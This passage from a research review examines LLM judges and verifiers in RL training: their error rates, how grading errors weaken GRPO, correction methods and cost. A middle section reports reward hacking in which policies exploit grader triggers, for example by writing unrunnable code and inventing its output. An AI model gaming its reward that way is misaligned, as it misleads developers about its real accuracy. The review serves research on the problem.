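Random guessing had a precision of 17%, so about 17 in every 100 of these responses were correct. Out of 100 such responses, an untrained 1.5-billion-parameter judge accepts 8 or 9 of the 17 correct ones and 4 or 5 of the 83 wrong ones. An untrained 7-billion-parameter judge accepts roughly half as many wrong responses but barely more of the correct ones. The general-verifier model, with 1.5 billion parameters, accepts about 15 of the 17 correct responses and fewer than 2 wrong ones. Some of its advantage may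 come from the prompt, since Huang and colleagues added the original question to the trained verifiers' prompts.

Training helped even more in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, where the judges were given all responses, not only those a rule had rejected. When asked for a direct True or False, Qwen3-0.6B agreed with the labels on 71% of GSM8K answers and 59% of MATH answers. Fine-tuning raised its agreement to 97% and 91%. The paper's classifier, about a third the size of Qwen3-0.6B, reached 99% and 94%, matching Qwen3-14B without fine-tuning. It also scored 95% on ASDiv, a set of word problems left out of its training data, compared with 76% for Qwen3-0.6B without fine-tuning. Another language model supplied both the training and test labels, so a trained judge gains from learning that model's labeling patterns. This effect is probably small, because human annotators agreed with 97.5% of the labels they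 checked.

*VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests judges on 3,989 university- and competition-level questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, wrote one long response to each question. Human experts labelled all the responses, and 45% were correct. The judges saw the whole response and the reference answer, and were limited to either 8 or about 4,000 tokens of output. The last column below is calculated from the accuracy, the recall and the share of correct responses.

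| Judge | Output limit | Accuracy | Recall | Wrong responses accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xVerify-3B (trained) | 8 | 89% | 85% | about 8% |
| xVerify-3B (trained) | 4,000 | 89% | 85% | about 7% |
| general-verifier (trained) | 4,000 | 79% | 93% | about 32% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8 | 84% | 94% | about 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4,000 | 82% | 76% | about 12% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4,000 | 84% | 91% | about 21% |

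Li and colleagues conclude that specialised verifiers are more accurate but miss valid variants, while general models accept more correct answers but also more wrong ones. In mathematics, with an 8-token limit, the specialised xVerify-3B accepted 57% of the correct answers, while the general model Qwen2.5-7B accepted 92%.

However, the contrast is less stable than that summary implies. Qwen2.5-7B became the stricter judge of the pair, with lower overall recall, once it had room to reason. The general-verifier model, which did well on Huang and colleagues' test, accepted about a third of the wrong responses here. Li and colleagues gave every model the prompt written for xVerify, so the other trained verifiers may have been at a disadvantage. Qwen3-14B, a general model with no special training, matched the best xVerify model's accuracy of 91%. Size alone doesn't explain this, since the larger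 Qwen3-32B reached only 85%, about the same as Qwen3-8B.

### Judging without a reference answer

Small judges do much worse when they have nothing to compare a response with. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (Wang, Brahman and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models with 270 million to 8 billion parameters on RewardBench 2, where the judge has to pick the best of four responses to a prompt, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The paper tried three ordinary ways of asking for a judgement and its own method, FLIP.

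| Method | On-topic answers | Factual accuracy | Precise instructions | Mathematics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate each response alone | 19.5% | 16.4% | 12.2% | 21.2% | 17.3% |
| Rank all four together | 27.3% | 19.5% | 18.0% | 19.1% | 21.0% |
| Compare them in pairs | 24.2% | 20.0% | 17.2% | 17.5% | 19.7% |
| FLIP | 59.6% | 27.9% | 23.3% | 27.2% | 34.5% |

All three ordinary methods averaged below chance. Unusable replies and tied ratings are probably part of the cause, since bad judgement alone doesn't easily produce scores that low. OLMo2-1B, for instance, was right in only 1.7% of pairwise comparisons.

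In FLIP, the model sees only the response and, instead of judging it, writes the instruction that most plausibly led to it. A program then compares this guess with the real instruction, using the same word-overlap F1 that Jayadas and colleagues used to grade answers. Suppose the instruction was "List three causes of the French Revolution". For a response about bread recipes, the guess would share almost no words with the instruction, and the reward would be near 0. For a response about the American Revolution, the guess would share six of seven words, and the reward would be 0.86. A response that lists three false causes of the French Revolution could still earn the full 1.0.

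This explains why most of the gain is in recognising on-topic answers. A model can usually infer the question from a wrong calculation as well as from a right one, and on mathematics FLIP is barely better than guessing. It can catch a factual error if the error changes the apparent question. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a response names the panda as the animal symbolising the United States, and the model infers a question about China. They think FLIP works because small models are better at writing than at judging, and its relative advantage was largest for models of around a billion parameters. They left out prompts that a model should refuse and questions with one-word answers, and they acknowledge that a response could raise its score by copying the instruction.

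None of these studies ran the same judge on the same responses with and without a reference answer, and their tasks differ a lot. Providing a reference fairly clearly helps, but how much it helps is uncertain.

### Why the reading method can matter more than size

Xie and colleagues compared written verdicts, log-probabilities and probes on the same four Qwen3 models. The test covered 300 science questions, each with two responses and a rubric of 6 to 11 criteria, for a total of 4,518 decisions. Labels from GPT-4o were treated as correct. The measure was macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for recognising satisfied and unsatisfied criteria. A judge that always answers Yes gets an F1 score of zero for unsatisfied criteria. If 80% of the criteria were satisfied, it would be right 80% of the time but have a macro-F1 of only 0.44.

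| Judge | Written verdict | Log-probability | Probe | Written verdict after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.413 | 0.433 | 0.793 | 0.607 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.443 | 0.449 | 0.835 | 0.708 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.496 | 0.738 | 0.851 | 0.673 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.609 | 0.756 | 0.864 | 0.642 |

Replacing the 1.7-billion-parameter model's written verdict with a probe added 0.39, while keeping the written verdict and moving to a model almost five times as large added 0.17. Even the smallest model's probe beat the largest model's written verdicts and log-probabilities.

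Xie and colleagues infer that the small models' hidden states contain information about whether a criterion is met, but that this information doesn't reliably reach the output. A model learns to turn hidden states into the word Yes or No during general training, which put little pressure on it to do so accurately for science rubrics, whereas a probe learns its own mapping from the hidden states. Only the probe was right in 33.0% of the decisions, and only the written verdict was right in 7.8%.

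A constant bias towards one answer could by itself produce much of this gap. If a judge's log-probability difference Δ is usually around 3 when a criterion is met and around 1 when it isn't, its scores separate the two cases well. But Xie and colleagues count any Δ above zero as Yes, so they would record Yes in both cases. Training a probe also fits the offset b, which corrects the cut-off. Fitting a cut-off for the log-probability score might therefore improve its results too.

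The probe also had the advantage of learning from GPT-4o's labels, which the untrained methods did not have. The last column is a fairer comparison because fine-tuning used such labels too. At 1.7 billion parameters, fine-tuning narrows the gap from 0.39 to 0.13. Some of the remaining gap may exist because the fine-tuning examples contained whole rubrics with a list of verdicts, while the test presented one criterion at a time.

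The probe doesn't seem to need many labels. It reached 0.767 with 50 training questions and 0.805 with 100. However, it may have learned something narrower than rubric judgement. One of the two responses to each question was the dataset's reference answer and the other came from Qwen3-4B, so recognising who wrote a response could help predict its labels. When the researchers switched to responses from two other models, the same probe scored 0.741, a clear drop but still far above the written verdict (0.394) and the log-probability (0.424).

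The choice between reading a judge's written verdict and using a probe also matters less on easier material. Xie and colleagues built a second test from general prompts, with six criteria each, and measured weighted accuracy. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.888 by written verdict and 0.914 by probe. The fine-tuned 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 0.902 by written verdict, higher than the untuned version's 0.875 by probe. Xie and colleagues then used the 1.7-billion-parameter probe to train a policy on the science questions, where its lead over written verdicts was largest.

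### Which way judges err

Most LLM judges are too lenient. Gupta and Joshi cite a study on 500 MATH problems in which an LLM verifier accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of the correct ones. The study's rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of the correct ones. LLM judges that grade against rubrics also tend to be too lenient. On science rubrics, a weak judge credited 19.8% of the criteria that a panel of the strongest models judged unmet and denied 4.4% of those the panel judged met. On medical rubrics, the figures were 10.3% and 6.8%.

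There are clear exceptions. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) measured the errors of three scalar reward models, treating a positive score as acceptance and a negative one as rejection.

| Reward model | Task | Wrong responses accepted | Correct responses rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B-RM | GSM8K | 2.0% | 39.2% |
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM-Mistral-Data | GSM8K | 21.6% | 32.4% |
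| RM-Mistral-7B | APPS (programming) | 53% | 23.3% |

AceMath-7B-RM behaves like a strict rule, which is a considerable advantage when the policy is weak. If the policy solves 100 of 1,000 problems, AceMath-7B-RM would accept about 61 correct responses and 18 wrong ones, so 77% of the accepted responses would be correct. The Llama-based model would accept about 68 correct responses and 194 wrong ones, so only 26% would be correct.

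Those rates depend on the cut-off and the test responses that El Mansouri and colleagues used. A cut-off at zero is somewhat arbitrary for a score of this kind, and with a lower one AceMath-7B-RM would have rejected fewer correct responses and accepted more wrong ones. The wrong responses were also artificial. For GSM8K, the researchers held out about 1,500 problems and changed numbers in half of the correct answers. A solution with an altered number tends to contradict itself, whereas a policy's own mistakes usually lead consistently to the wrong result and are harder to spot. The 2.0% is therefore probably too low for real rollouts.

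The untrained judges in Huang and colleagues' test were also strict, rejecting about half of the correct answers and accepting only around 5% or less of the wrong ones. They had a reference answer, but the test was designed so that correct answers looked different from it. A judge that can't match an answer to the reference will tend to reject it. Gupta and Joshi conclude that a grader's tendency to be too strict or too lenient depends more on what it checks and who built it than on whether it is a program or a model.

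A verifier's accuracy also depends on the policy it grades. In another study that Gupta and Joshi describe, a verifier without reference answers correctly rejected 68% of wrong responses from a weak generator but only 17% of those from a strong one. It also rejected 49.0% of the correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter.

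## How grading errors change what the model learns

GRPO scores each rollout relative to its group, so training depends on the gap between the average rewards of correct and wrong rollouts. A perfect grader gives a gap of 1, and errors narrow it. The gap is easiest to calculate when errors are random, meaning that the chance of an error depends only on whether the rollout is correct.

### How random errors shrink the learning signal

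Write FP for the false-positive rate, FN for the false-negative rate and p for the share of the policy's rollouts that are correct. A correct rollout earns 1 − FN on average and a wrong one earns FP, so the gap between them is:

J = 1 − FP − FN

J equals the grader's recall minus its false-positive rate (FP). If a fraction p of the rollouts in a group are correct, the group's average reward is FP + Jp. GRPO subtracts that average, which on average leaves J(1 − p) for a correct rollout and −Jp for a wrong one. A perfect grader would leave 1 − p and −p, so random errors multiply the learning signal by J. If a grader accepts correct and wrong responses equally often, J is 0 and there is no learning signal. If it accepts wrong responses more often than correct ones, J is negative.

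El Mansouri and colleagues proved that this scaling is exact for Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Standard GRPO does, and errors change the standard deviation too. The fraction of the signal that survives is then:

J × √(p(1 − p)) ÷ √(m(1 − m)), where m = FP + Jp

*Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Yet Noisy Rewards Under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested a rule-based checker and an LLM verifier on 500 MATH problems. The table applies both formulas to the checker and the verifier, and assumes that their errors are random in the sense above, which average error rates can't establish.

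| Grader | FP | FN | J | Signal left if the policy is right 60% of the time | Signal left if it is right 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 | 88% | 94% |
| LLM verifier | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 | 51% | 31% |

The LLM verifier loses more of the signal when the policy is weak. With a perfect grader, a rare correct answer gets a large advantage because few other answers in its group are rewarded. False positives shrink that advantage by rewarding wrong answers too. Two graders with the same J can therefore keep very different shares of the signal. If J is 0.5 and the policy is right 10% of the time, a grader that makes only false negatives keeps 69% of the signal, and one that makes only false positives keeps 30%. For a policy that is right 90% of the time, the two figures swap.

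The LLM verifier's precision also drops as the policy gets weaker, from 79% when the policy is right 60% of the time to 22% when it is right 10% of the time. Even then, a correct response is 2.5 times as likely to earn the reward as a wrong one, so the average update still points in the right direction.

However, individual updates can be pure noise. If all eight rollouts in a group are wrong, the rule rejects them all and the prompt contributes nothing to the update. The LLM verifier accepts at least one with probability 1 − 0.664⁸, or 96%, if its errors are independent. If it accepts three, each gets an advantage of +1.29, the same as three correct answers among eight would get. The effects of these mistaken rewards mostly cancel out over many prompts, but they make every update less precise.

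Grading errors within a group are often correlated. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* points out that the earlier theoretical work on noisy verifiers assumes they are independent. Xin measured a correlation of 0.53 for a rule. If the LLM verifier's errors were equally correlated, the 96% would fall to about 62% in a simple model where each group has its own error rate. In more groups, every answer would then get the same grade, so those groups would produce no update.

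### Training with random errors

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what J implies for a whole training run. Without a KL penalty, the share of correct answers to a prompt changes at this rate, where η is the learning rate:

rate of change of p = η × J × p²(1 − p)² ÷ √(m(1 − m))

Everything in the formula except J is positive, so the sign of J decides whether accuracy rises or falls. If J is above zero, the policy eventually reaches full accuracy, and errors only change how long that takes. False negatives can make it take much longer, mainly by slowing the last part of training. With false negatives, the share of wrong answers eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is training time, instead of 1/t². This is because rejected correct answers keep turning up in every group, so the few remaining wrong ones don't stand out. The formula also gives no progress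 when p is exactly 0, since training can't reinforce an answer the policy never produces.

To test the prediction, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on Python programming problems and flipped the verdicts at chosen rates. Accuracy on held-out problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. At the end of training, the noisy runs still scored below the run with clean rewards. For J = 0.3, Gupta and Joshi list final scores of 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 for clean rewards. The standard-deviation term also predicts a lower score when most errors are false positives, if the policy is usually wrong.

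El Mansouri and colleagues injected random errors into the training of five small models with Dr. GRPO and found larger losses.

| Policy | Test | No errors | J = 0.7 | J = 0.3 | J = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | GSM8K | 74.3% | 69.4% | 62.2% | 48.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | GSM8K | 65.7% | 59.8% | 50.2% | 35.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | MATH | 48.9% | 39.7% | 34.2% | not run |
| Llama-3.2-3B | MATH | 52.8% | 51.0% | 52.6% | not run |
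| Qwen3-4B | MATH | 52.2% | 39.5% | 24.9% | not run |

At J = 0.3, Qwen3-4B lost 27 points and Llama-3.2-3B lost almost nothing, so J doesn't predict the size of the loss. Llama-3.2-3B may have gained little from training even with clean rewards, which would leave it little to lose.

The KL penalty explains part of the disagreement with Rad and colleagues. Its pull towards the starting model is equally strong whatever J is, but errors weaken the pull of the reward, so the policy settles closer to where it began. El Mansouri and colleagues proved that this resting point is strictly worse than the one for clean rewards, so longer training wouldn't close the gap. Their runs also left out clipping. Gupta and Joshi note that restoring it in a short test raised the noisy result by about 6 points. But when J is negative, a KL penalty can stop the policy from collapsing completely, according to the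 analysis by Rad and colleagues.

In *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, the researchers injected false positives and false negatives into GSM8K rewards for Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. Sampling more rollouts per problem didn't close the accuracy gap either. Extra rollouts make each update more precise without adding updates, so this result is weaker evidence about what a longer run would do.

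Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) report the most optimistic result in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*. When they flipped 40% of the rewards in mathematics training, Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 5% to 72%, compared with 75% for clean rewards. Gupta and Joshi note that the flips applied to whole questions. J is therefore −1 on flipped questions and +1 on the others, with an average of 0.2. Since the policy uses the same weights for every question, the 60% that reward correct reasoning probably outweigh the 40% that punish it. At 50% flips, where the average J is 0, the policy learned nothing. However, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30% flips, where the average J is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning.

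### Systematic errors the policy can't exploit

Real graders make the same mistakes repeatedly. An error is systematic if it depends on some property of the response or the prompt, such as a particular format. Whether such an error does lasting damage depends largely on whether the policy can learn to produce that property and earn reward for it.

Gaps in unit test coverage can cause systematic grading errors that seem hard to exploit. Suppose a task asks for the largest number in a list, and every test uses positive numbers. A program that starts its search from 0 passes, although it gives the wrong answer for a list of negative numbers. The tests accept that program every time, but the trick is useless on other tasks.

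In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied such errors in MBPP, a set of short Python problems. According to Gupta and Joshi, the original tests accepted 15.3% of the untrained model's programs that a larger set of tests rejected, although only about half of the disputed programs were wrong. Training with the original tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points, but accuracy on held-out problems differed by only 0.2 points. The policy didn't produce more wrongly accepted programs over 800 steps. Sixteen samples per task were enough to predict where the tests would reward wrong code, and repairing the 18 worst test suites removed about half of the problem.

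Wrong answer keys do more damage. Zhu and Kang replaced correct reference answers with the model's own wrong answers. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the keys were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. Earlier experiments had suggested a much smaller loss. In a summary of this work, the investment firm Bridgewater (2026) explains that the earlier "100% incorrect" training data contained many correct answers because the checker used to select wrong answers had rejected correct ones. Selecting wrong answers with a low-recall checker can therefore make training look more robust to bad labels than it is.

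### Errors the policy can trigger

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, by Egashira and colleagues, compares several kinds of grading error in one controlled setting. The task was to add and subtract decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check the answers exactly, so the researchers could add grading errors of their choice and still measure true accuracy. They trained each policy for 500 steps with four rollouts per problem.

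| Added error | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accept a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Reject a random half of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Reject responses that use a common LaTeX bracket | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accept answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accept any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accept any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

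Before training, the two policies answered correctly about 21% and 16% of the time. The random errors and the rejected format mostly lowered accuracy by a few points, while the false positives that the policy could trigger lowered it far more. Once nearly every rollout triggers acceptance, rewards within a group are equal and the policy stops learning.

Rewarding the word "Certainly" stopped progress early, but rewarding "python" destroyed abilities the policy already had. The effects differed because policies rewarded for "Certainly" opened with it and then mostly reasoned correctly, while those rewarded for "python" wrote code they couldn't run and then made up its output.

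To measure this difference, Egashira and colleagues computed the average advantage that rollouts containing a phrase would get from a perfect grader. They call this the phrase's conditional advantage. They then trained OLMo3-7B 51 more times, each time with a different three-word phrase as the trigger.

| Phrase | Share of rollouts before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
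| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

Rewarding phrases that tend to accompany correct answers produced a plateau. Rewarding phrases that accompany wrong answers caused a collapse if the phrases were common at the start, but rare ones tended to disappear. This is probably because the policy learns to solve the problems before a rare phrase can spread, after which the phrase no longer adds any reward.

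J measured before training can overpredict or underpredict how much the model improves. Egashira and colleagues halved the tolerance for near misses by accepting errors only above the true value, or only below it. This lowered the initial false-positive rate and so raised J, but training results were worse, perhaps because the grader rewarded consistent over- or underestimation. A grader that rejected every correct answer written in English began with a J near zero, but Qwen3-1.7B learned to answer in Chinese and then improved almost normally.

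The trigger's reliability also matters, since the policies didn't exploit "python" when it got answers accepted only half the time. An instruction-tuned model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, never wrote the word, so the error didn't affect its training. A small policy can be unaffected by a grading error because it never writes the trigger, but another model of the same size may write it.

### When hacking grows

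Two papers from late 2026 try to explain why some false positives spread. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) calls any wrong response that the verifier accepts a "hack" and tracks the hacked share q, the fraction of accepted responses that are hacks. Reward and q can rise together. If the acceptance rate rises from 50% to 60% while q rises from 20% to 40%, the share of correct responses falls from 40% to 36%.

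Their analysis assumes a fixed verifier with no false negatives, and exact gradients instead of sampled rollouts. For each kind of response, let s be the change in the model's weights that most quickly raises its log-probability. The hacked share grows when:

(s_hack − s_correct) · (s_correct − s_rejected) + q × |s_hack − s_correct|² > 0

The first term is positive if the changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones also favour hacks over correct responses. Moya and colleagues call this leakage. The second term is never negative and increases with q, so hacking can lead to more hacking.

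The simplest case has one correct, one hacked and one rejected response, each with its own adjustable score. The first term is then −1 and the second is 2q, so the hacked share grows only if hacks make up more than half of the accepted responses. In a real language model, the responses share weights, and leakage can make the hacked share grow even when it starts much lower.

Moya and colleagues also proved that, in the worst case, hacks can't be detected from the training record alone. The record contains prompts, responses and verdicts, and it would look the same if every accepted response were correct. No adjustment based only on the record can therefore guarantee fewer hacks without also risking correct responses. A developer can get more information by reading some of the accepted responses, and the paper proposes a correction based on such audits. In an experiment with a language model,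 verifier reward rose while correctness fell, and the correction reversed the fall.

Egashira and colleagues tried a cruder source of outside information by replacing the faulty grader with a perfect one at regular intervals. Using the perfect grader on one step in ten was enough for a policy that would have plateaued to keep improving, though with a delay. Preventing the "python" collapse required the perfect grader on one step in two. In most cases the policy kept producing the trigger but learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

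*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) examines how prompts influence one another. Li and colleagues trained a transformer with about 100,000 parameters on 64 single-digit multiplication problems, for which they could calculate the probability of every possible answer. The verifier accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer per problem. They varied how many problems shared the same accepted wrong answer without changing the false-positive rate.

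Before training, hacks (wrong answers that the grader accepted) made up 12.8% of accepted answers. Training reduced this share to 2.5% when each wrong answer was acceptable on only one problem. When the same wrong answer was acceptable on all 64 problems, the average share rose to 16.0%, and true accuracy was 84.0% instead of 97.4%. When each problem had its own copy of the network, the share of hacks no longer depended on how many problems shared a wrong answer.

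Suppose 97 is a wrong answer that the grader accepts on some problems and rejects on others. Training raises its probability when it is accepted and lowers it when it is rejected. Because the model uses the same weights for every problem, each update also affects its answers to the others. In a simplified version of the theory, 97 becomes more likely overall when the share of problems on which it is accepted exceeds the policy's overall acceptance rate. If that share is 30%, training makes 97 more likely while the policy's acceptance rate is 20% and less likely once that rate reaches 50%. In the full version, problems count for more if the model is already likely to answer 97 to them.

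This would explain why Zhang's faulty tests did little harm, since each test accepted different wrong programs, while "python" worked on every problem and led to collapse. Li, Pandey and Chen offer this as a hypothesis and haven't tested it on real language models. "Let me verify" also worked on every problem but did no harm, so working on every problem isn't enough to cause collapse. The toy results are also unstable. With one shared wrong answer, the final hacked share ranged from 2% to 56% across ten seeds, and whether training amplified or suppressed a hack depended on the learning rate.

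The choice of which grading errors to fix first can affect the model's accuracy. Li, Pandey and Chen compared two repairs that removed the same number of wrongly accepted answers. Removing the wrong answer shared by all problems gave 98.7% accuracy, while removing the scattered ones gave 90.9%. At a higher learning rate, the difference was 38 points.

### Correcting for known error rates

If errors are random and their rates are known, a developer can adjust the reward so that it is right on average:

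corrected reward = (reward − FP) ÷ J

With the LLM verifier's rates from MATH, an accepted response gets a reward of (1 − 0.336)/0.502, or about 1.32, and a rejected one gets −0.67. The average reward is then 0.838 × 1.32 − 0.162 × 0.67 = 1 for correct responses and 0 for wrong ones.

This correction only shifts and rescales the rewards, so standard GRPO cancels it. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore also replace the standard deviation in GRPO with an estimate of what it would be without grading errors. Dr. GRPO needs only the corrected reward. The researchers tested the method on GSM8K with two of the reward models whose error rates they had measured.

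| Policy | Reward model | J | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | Llama3.1-8B-ORM-Mistral-Data | 0.46 | 72.6% | 74.9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | AceMath-7B-RM | 0.59 | 70.9% | 73.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Llama3.1-8B-ORM-Mistral-Data | 0.46 | 64.0% | 68.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AceMath-7B-RM | 0.59 | 52.5% | 59.2% |

The correction helped in all four cases, by 2 to 7 points. However, with a single pair of error rates, it just divides every Dr. GRPO advantage by J, which is the same as giving the reward more weight relative to the KL penalty. Tuning the learning rate or the penalty might have the same effect. One of the runs with injected errors supports this. At J = 0.7, Llama-3.2-1B reached 71.0% with corrected rewards and 65.7% with clean ones. Corrected rewards can't contain more information than clean ones, so the clean run probably used a poor setting. El Mansouri and colleagues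 suggest instead that the correction acts as regularisation.

AceMath-7B-RM also has the higher J, yet both policies trained with it reached a lower accuracy. Its false-positive rate on real rollouts is probably higher than the measured rate, which would make its true J lower.

Estimating the rates requires responses whose correctness is known. El Mansouri and colleagues used 20% of GSM8K for this, and their theory guarantees only that the resulting J is within roughly 18% to 24% of the true value. The smaller J is, the more dividing by it magnifies errors in the estimate and noise in individual rewards. The rates can also change as the policy improves.

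Cai and colleagues derived an alternative method that needs only the false-negative rate. According to Gupta and Joshi, the method can estimate that rate during training by sending about 10% of a rule's rejections to a small verifier. It raised accuracy from 20.4% to 31.2% when the injected errors depended on format, but added only 1.2 to 2.8 points with real verifiers. It failed on Zhu and Kang's wrong answer keys even when given the true error rates.

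Nobody has tested either correction against errors that the policy can trigger. The first will probably fail because it depends only on the verdict, so a wrong answer containing "python" and a correct answer without it would still get the same corrected reward.

### Random rewards that improved scores

According to the theory, a model should learn nothing from a reward unrelated to correctness, which has a J of 0. But Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 500 MATH problems by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and most of the gain disappeared on the 2025 AIME, a newer competition.

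Researchers have proposed three explanations for the gain. The study attributes it to clipping, which keeps random updates from cancelling out and so strengthens what the model already tends to do, in this case reasoning in code-like steps, which works well on mathematics. A second group attributes the gain to memorised test problems. Given the first 60% of each problem in MATH, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the problems word for word, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark the model could not have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. A third group argues that clipping has too small an effect to explain the gain, reports gains on models from other families, and proposes the strength of the starting model as the explanation.

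More than one of these explanations could be true, and the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. Memorisation best explains the weak results on newer problems, but it explains the gains in other model families less well.

Lv and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-7B only for phrases such as "first, I need to" and never checked its answers. Its accuracy peaked above 70%, about the same as with 40% of the rewards flipped. The flipped rewards may therefore have done little harm because this model could reach that accuracy without having its answers graded, not because training is robust to grading errors.

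Anyone comparing a rule with a judge needs a control run in which the same policy trains on the same prompts with random rewards. If random rewards add 21 points and a judge adds 23, the judge's verdicts account for only about 2 of the 23. Gupta and Joshi also recommend a control that rewards only the format, at least two model families, and test problems newer than the model. Of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. Egashira and colleagues used decimal sums, which avoid the memorisation problem because a program generates new ones for every training step.

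## What a judge costs at each training step

GRPO uses a grade for every rollout, and the policy generates new rollouts at every step, so a training run can need tens of thousands of grades or more. A rule that compares answers runs on a CPU and takes very little compute, though unit tests take longer because they run the policy's code. An LLM judge must process the prompt and response for each grade, and with a rubric it may process them again for every criterion.

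### From calls to dollars

The number of judge calls in one training step is:

calls = prompts × rollouts per prompt × criteria per response ÷ criteria per call

If the developer pays a provider to run the judge, the cost is calls × tokens per call × price per token. If the developer runs the judge, the cost is the GPU-hours the judge uses × the price per GPU-hour.

Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on medical, legal and financial questions, using a judge to grade the answers by rubric. Each step had 120 prompts with 8 rollouts each, or 960 responses. The medical questions came from HealthBench, a set of health conversations with rubrics written by doctors, and averaged 11.6 criteria each. At one criterion per call, a step would need about 11,100 calls. The training judges graded up to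 three criteria per call, which reduced the total to about 4,100. This is slightly more than a third of 11,100 because the number of calls for each response is rounded up, so a response with ten criteria needs four calls.

The table shows what grading costs on these medical questions. The last column is the price per response multiplied by 96,000, the number of responses in a 100-step run.

| Judge | Calls per response | Tokens per response | Cost per 1,000 responses | Cost per run |
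|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.6 | 21,321 | $133.20 | about $12,800 |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.6 | 17,093 | $99.70 | about $9,600 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 4.3 | 5,498 | $0.77 | about $74 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 4.3 | 5,514 | $0.45 | about $43 |
| GPT-oss 20B | 4.3 | 6,157 | $0.08 | about $8 |

Plesner and colleagues used Opus and GPT-5.5 only to evaluate the finished policies, because training with them would have cost too much. Policies trained with the cheap judges scored close to the best in the study.

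Opus costs about 296 times as much as Gemma 4 26B. It uses 2.7 times as many calls and 1.4 times as many tokens per call, and each token costs about 77 times as much, so most of the gap comes from token prices. In a separate screening test, both models graded three criteria per call with little reasoning, and Opus still cost about 80 times as much. On this small sample, Opus's verdicts in this cheaper mode matched its verdicts when it graded one criterion per call 95.5% of the time.

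The number of tokens matters more when a judge reasons at length. In the same screening test, Qwen3.5 27B generated about 120 times as many tokens as Gemma 4 31B, a model of similar size, and cost 28 times as much.

Two of the prices in the table are uncertain. The GPT-oss figure is what one provider charged, about a third of the list price, so a run could cost $23 instead of $8. The figure for Gemma 4 26B is a list price, because the provider didn't report what it charged.

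The judge also processes more tokens if the policy starts to write longer responses during training, since every call includes the response. On the legal and financial questions, the average response grew from about 2,000 to about 4,900 tokens. If responses to the medical questions grew by 2,500 tokens, Gemma 4 26B would process about three times as many tokens as the table shows.

A developer can also run Gemma on their own hardware. Gemma 4 26B takes about 0.51 seconds to grade one response on an H100, a data-centre GPU, or about 14 H100-hours for the whole run. This is cheaper than paying a provider $43 only if an H100 costs less than about $3.20 an hour.

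Some of these grades don't help train the policy, because a group in which every rollout gets the same reward gives no signal. In *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter text classifier with a rule that checked its labels. When reinforcement learning began, only 19% to 29% of the groups, depending on the dataset, contained both right and wrong answers. They discarded the other groups and sampled more prompts. A rule can grade the extra rollouts with little compute, but a judge that gave the same verdicts would have had to grade between 3.5 and 5.3 groups for each useful one. Ties should be less common with rubric scores, which have more possible values than right-or-wrong verdicts.

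### Judge time and waiting time

An hour of judge calls can add less than an hour to training, because the calls don't depend on one another and many can run at once. The judge can also grade short rollouts while the policy is still generating long ones.

In the medical runs, Gemma 4 26B would need about 490 H100-seconds to grade one step. Suppose the policy takes 100 seconds to write its rollouts and 50 seconds to update its weights. If one H100 starts grading when all the rollouts are finished, the step takes 640 seconds. With eight H100s, grading takes about 61 seconds and the step takes 211. Both setups use the same amount of judge computation, but a developer who rents all eight GPUs for the whole run also pays for the time they sit idle.

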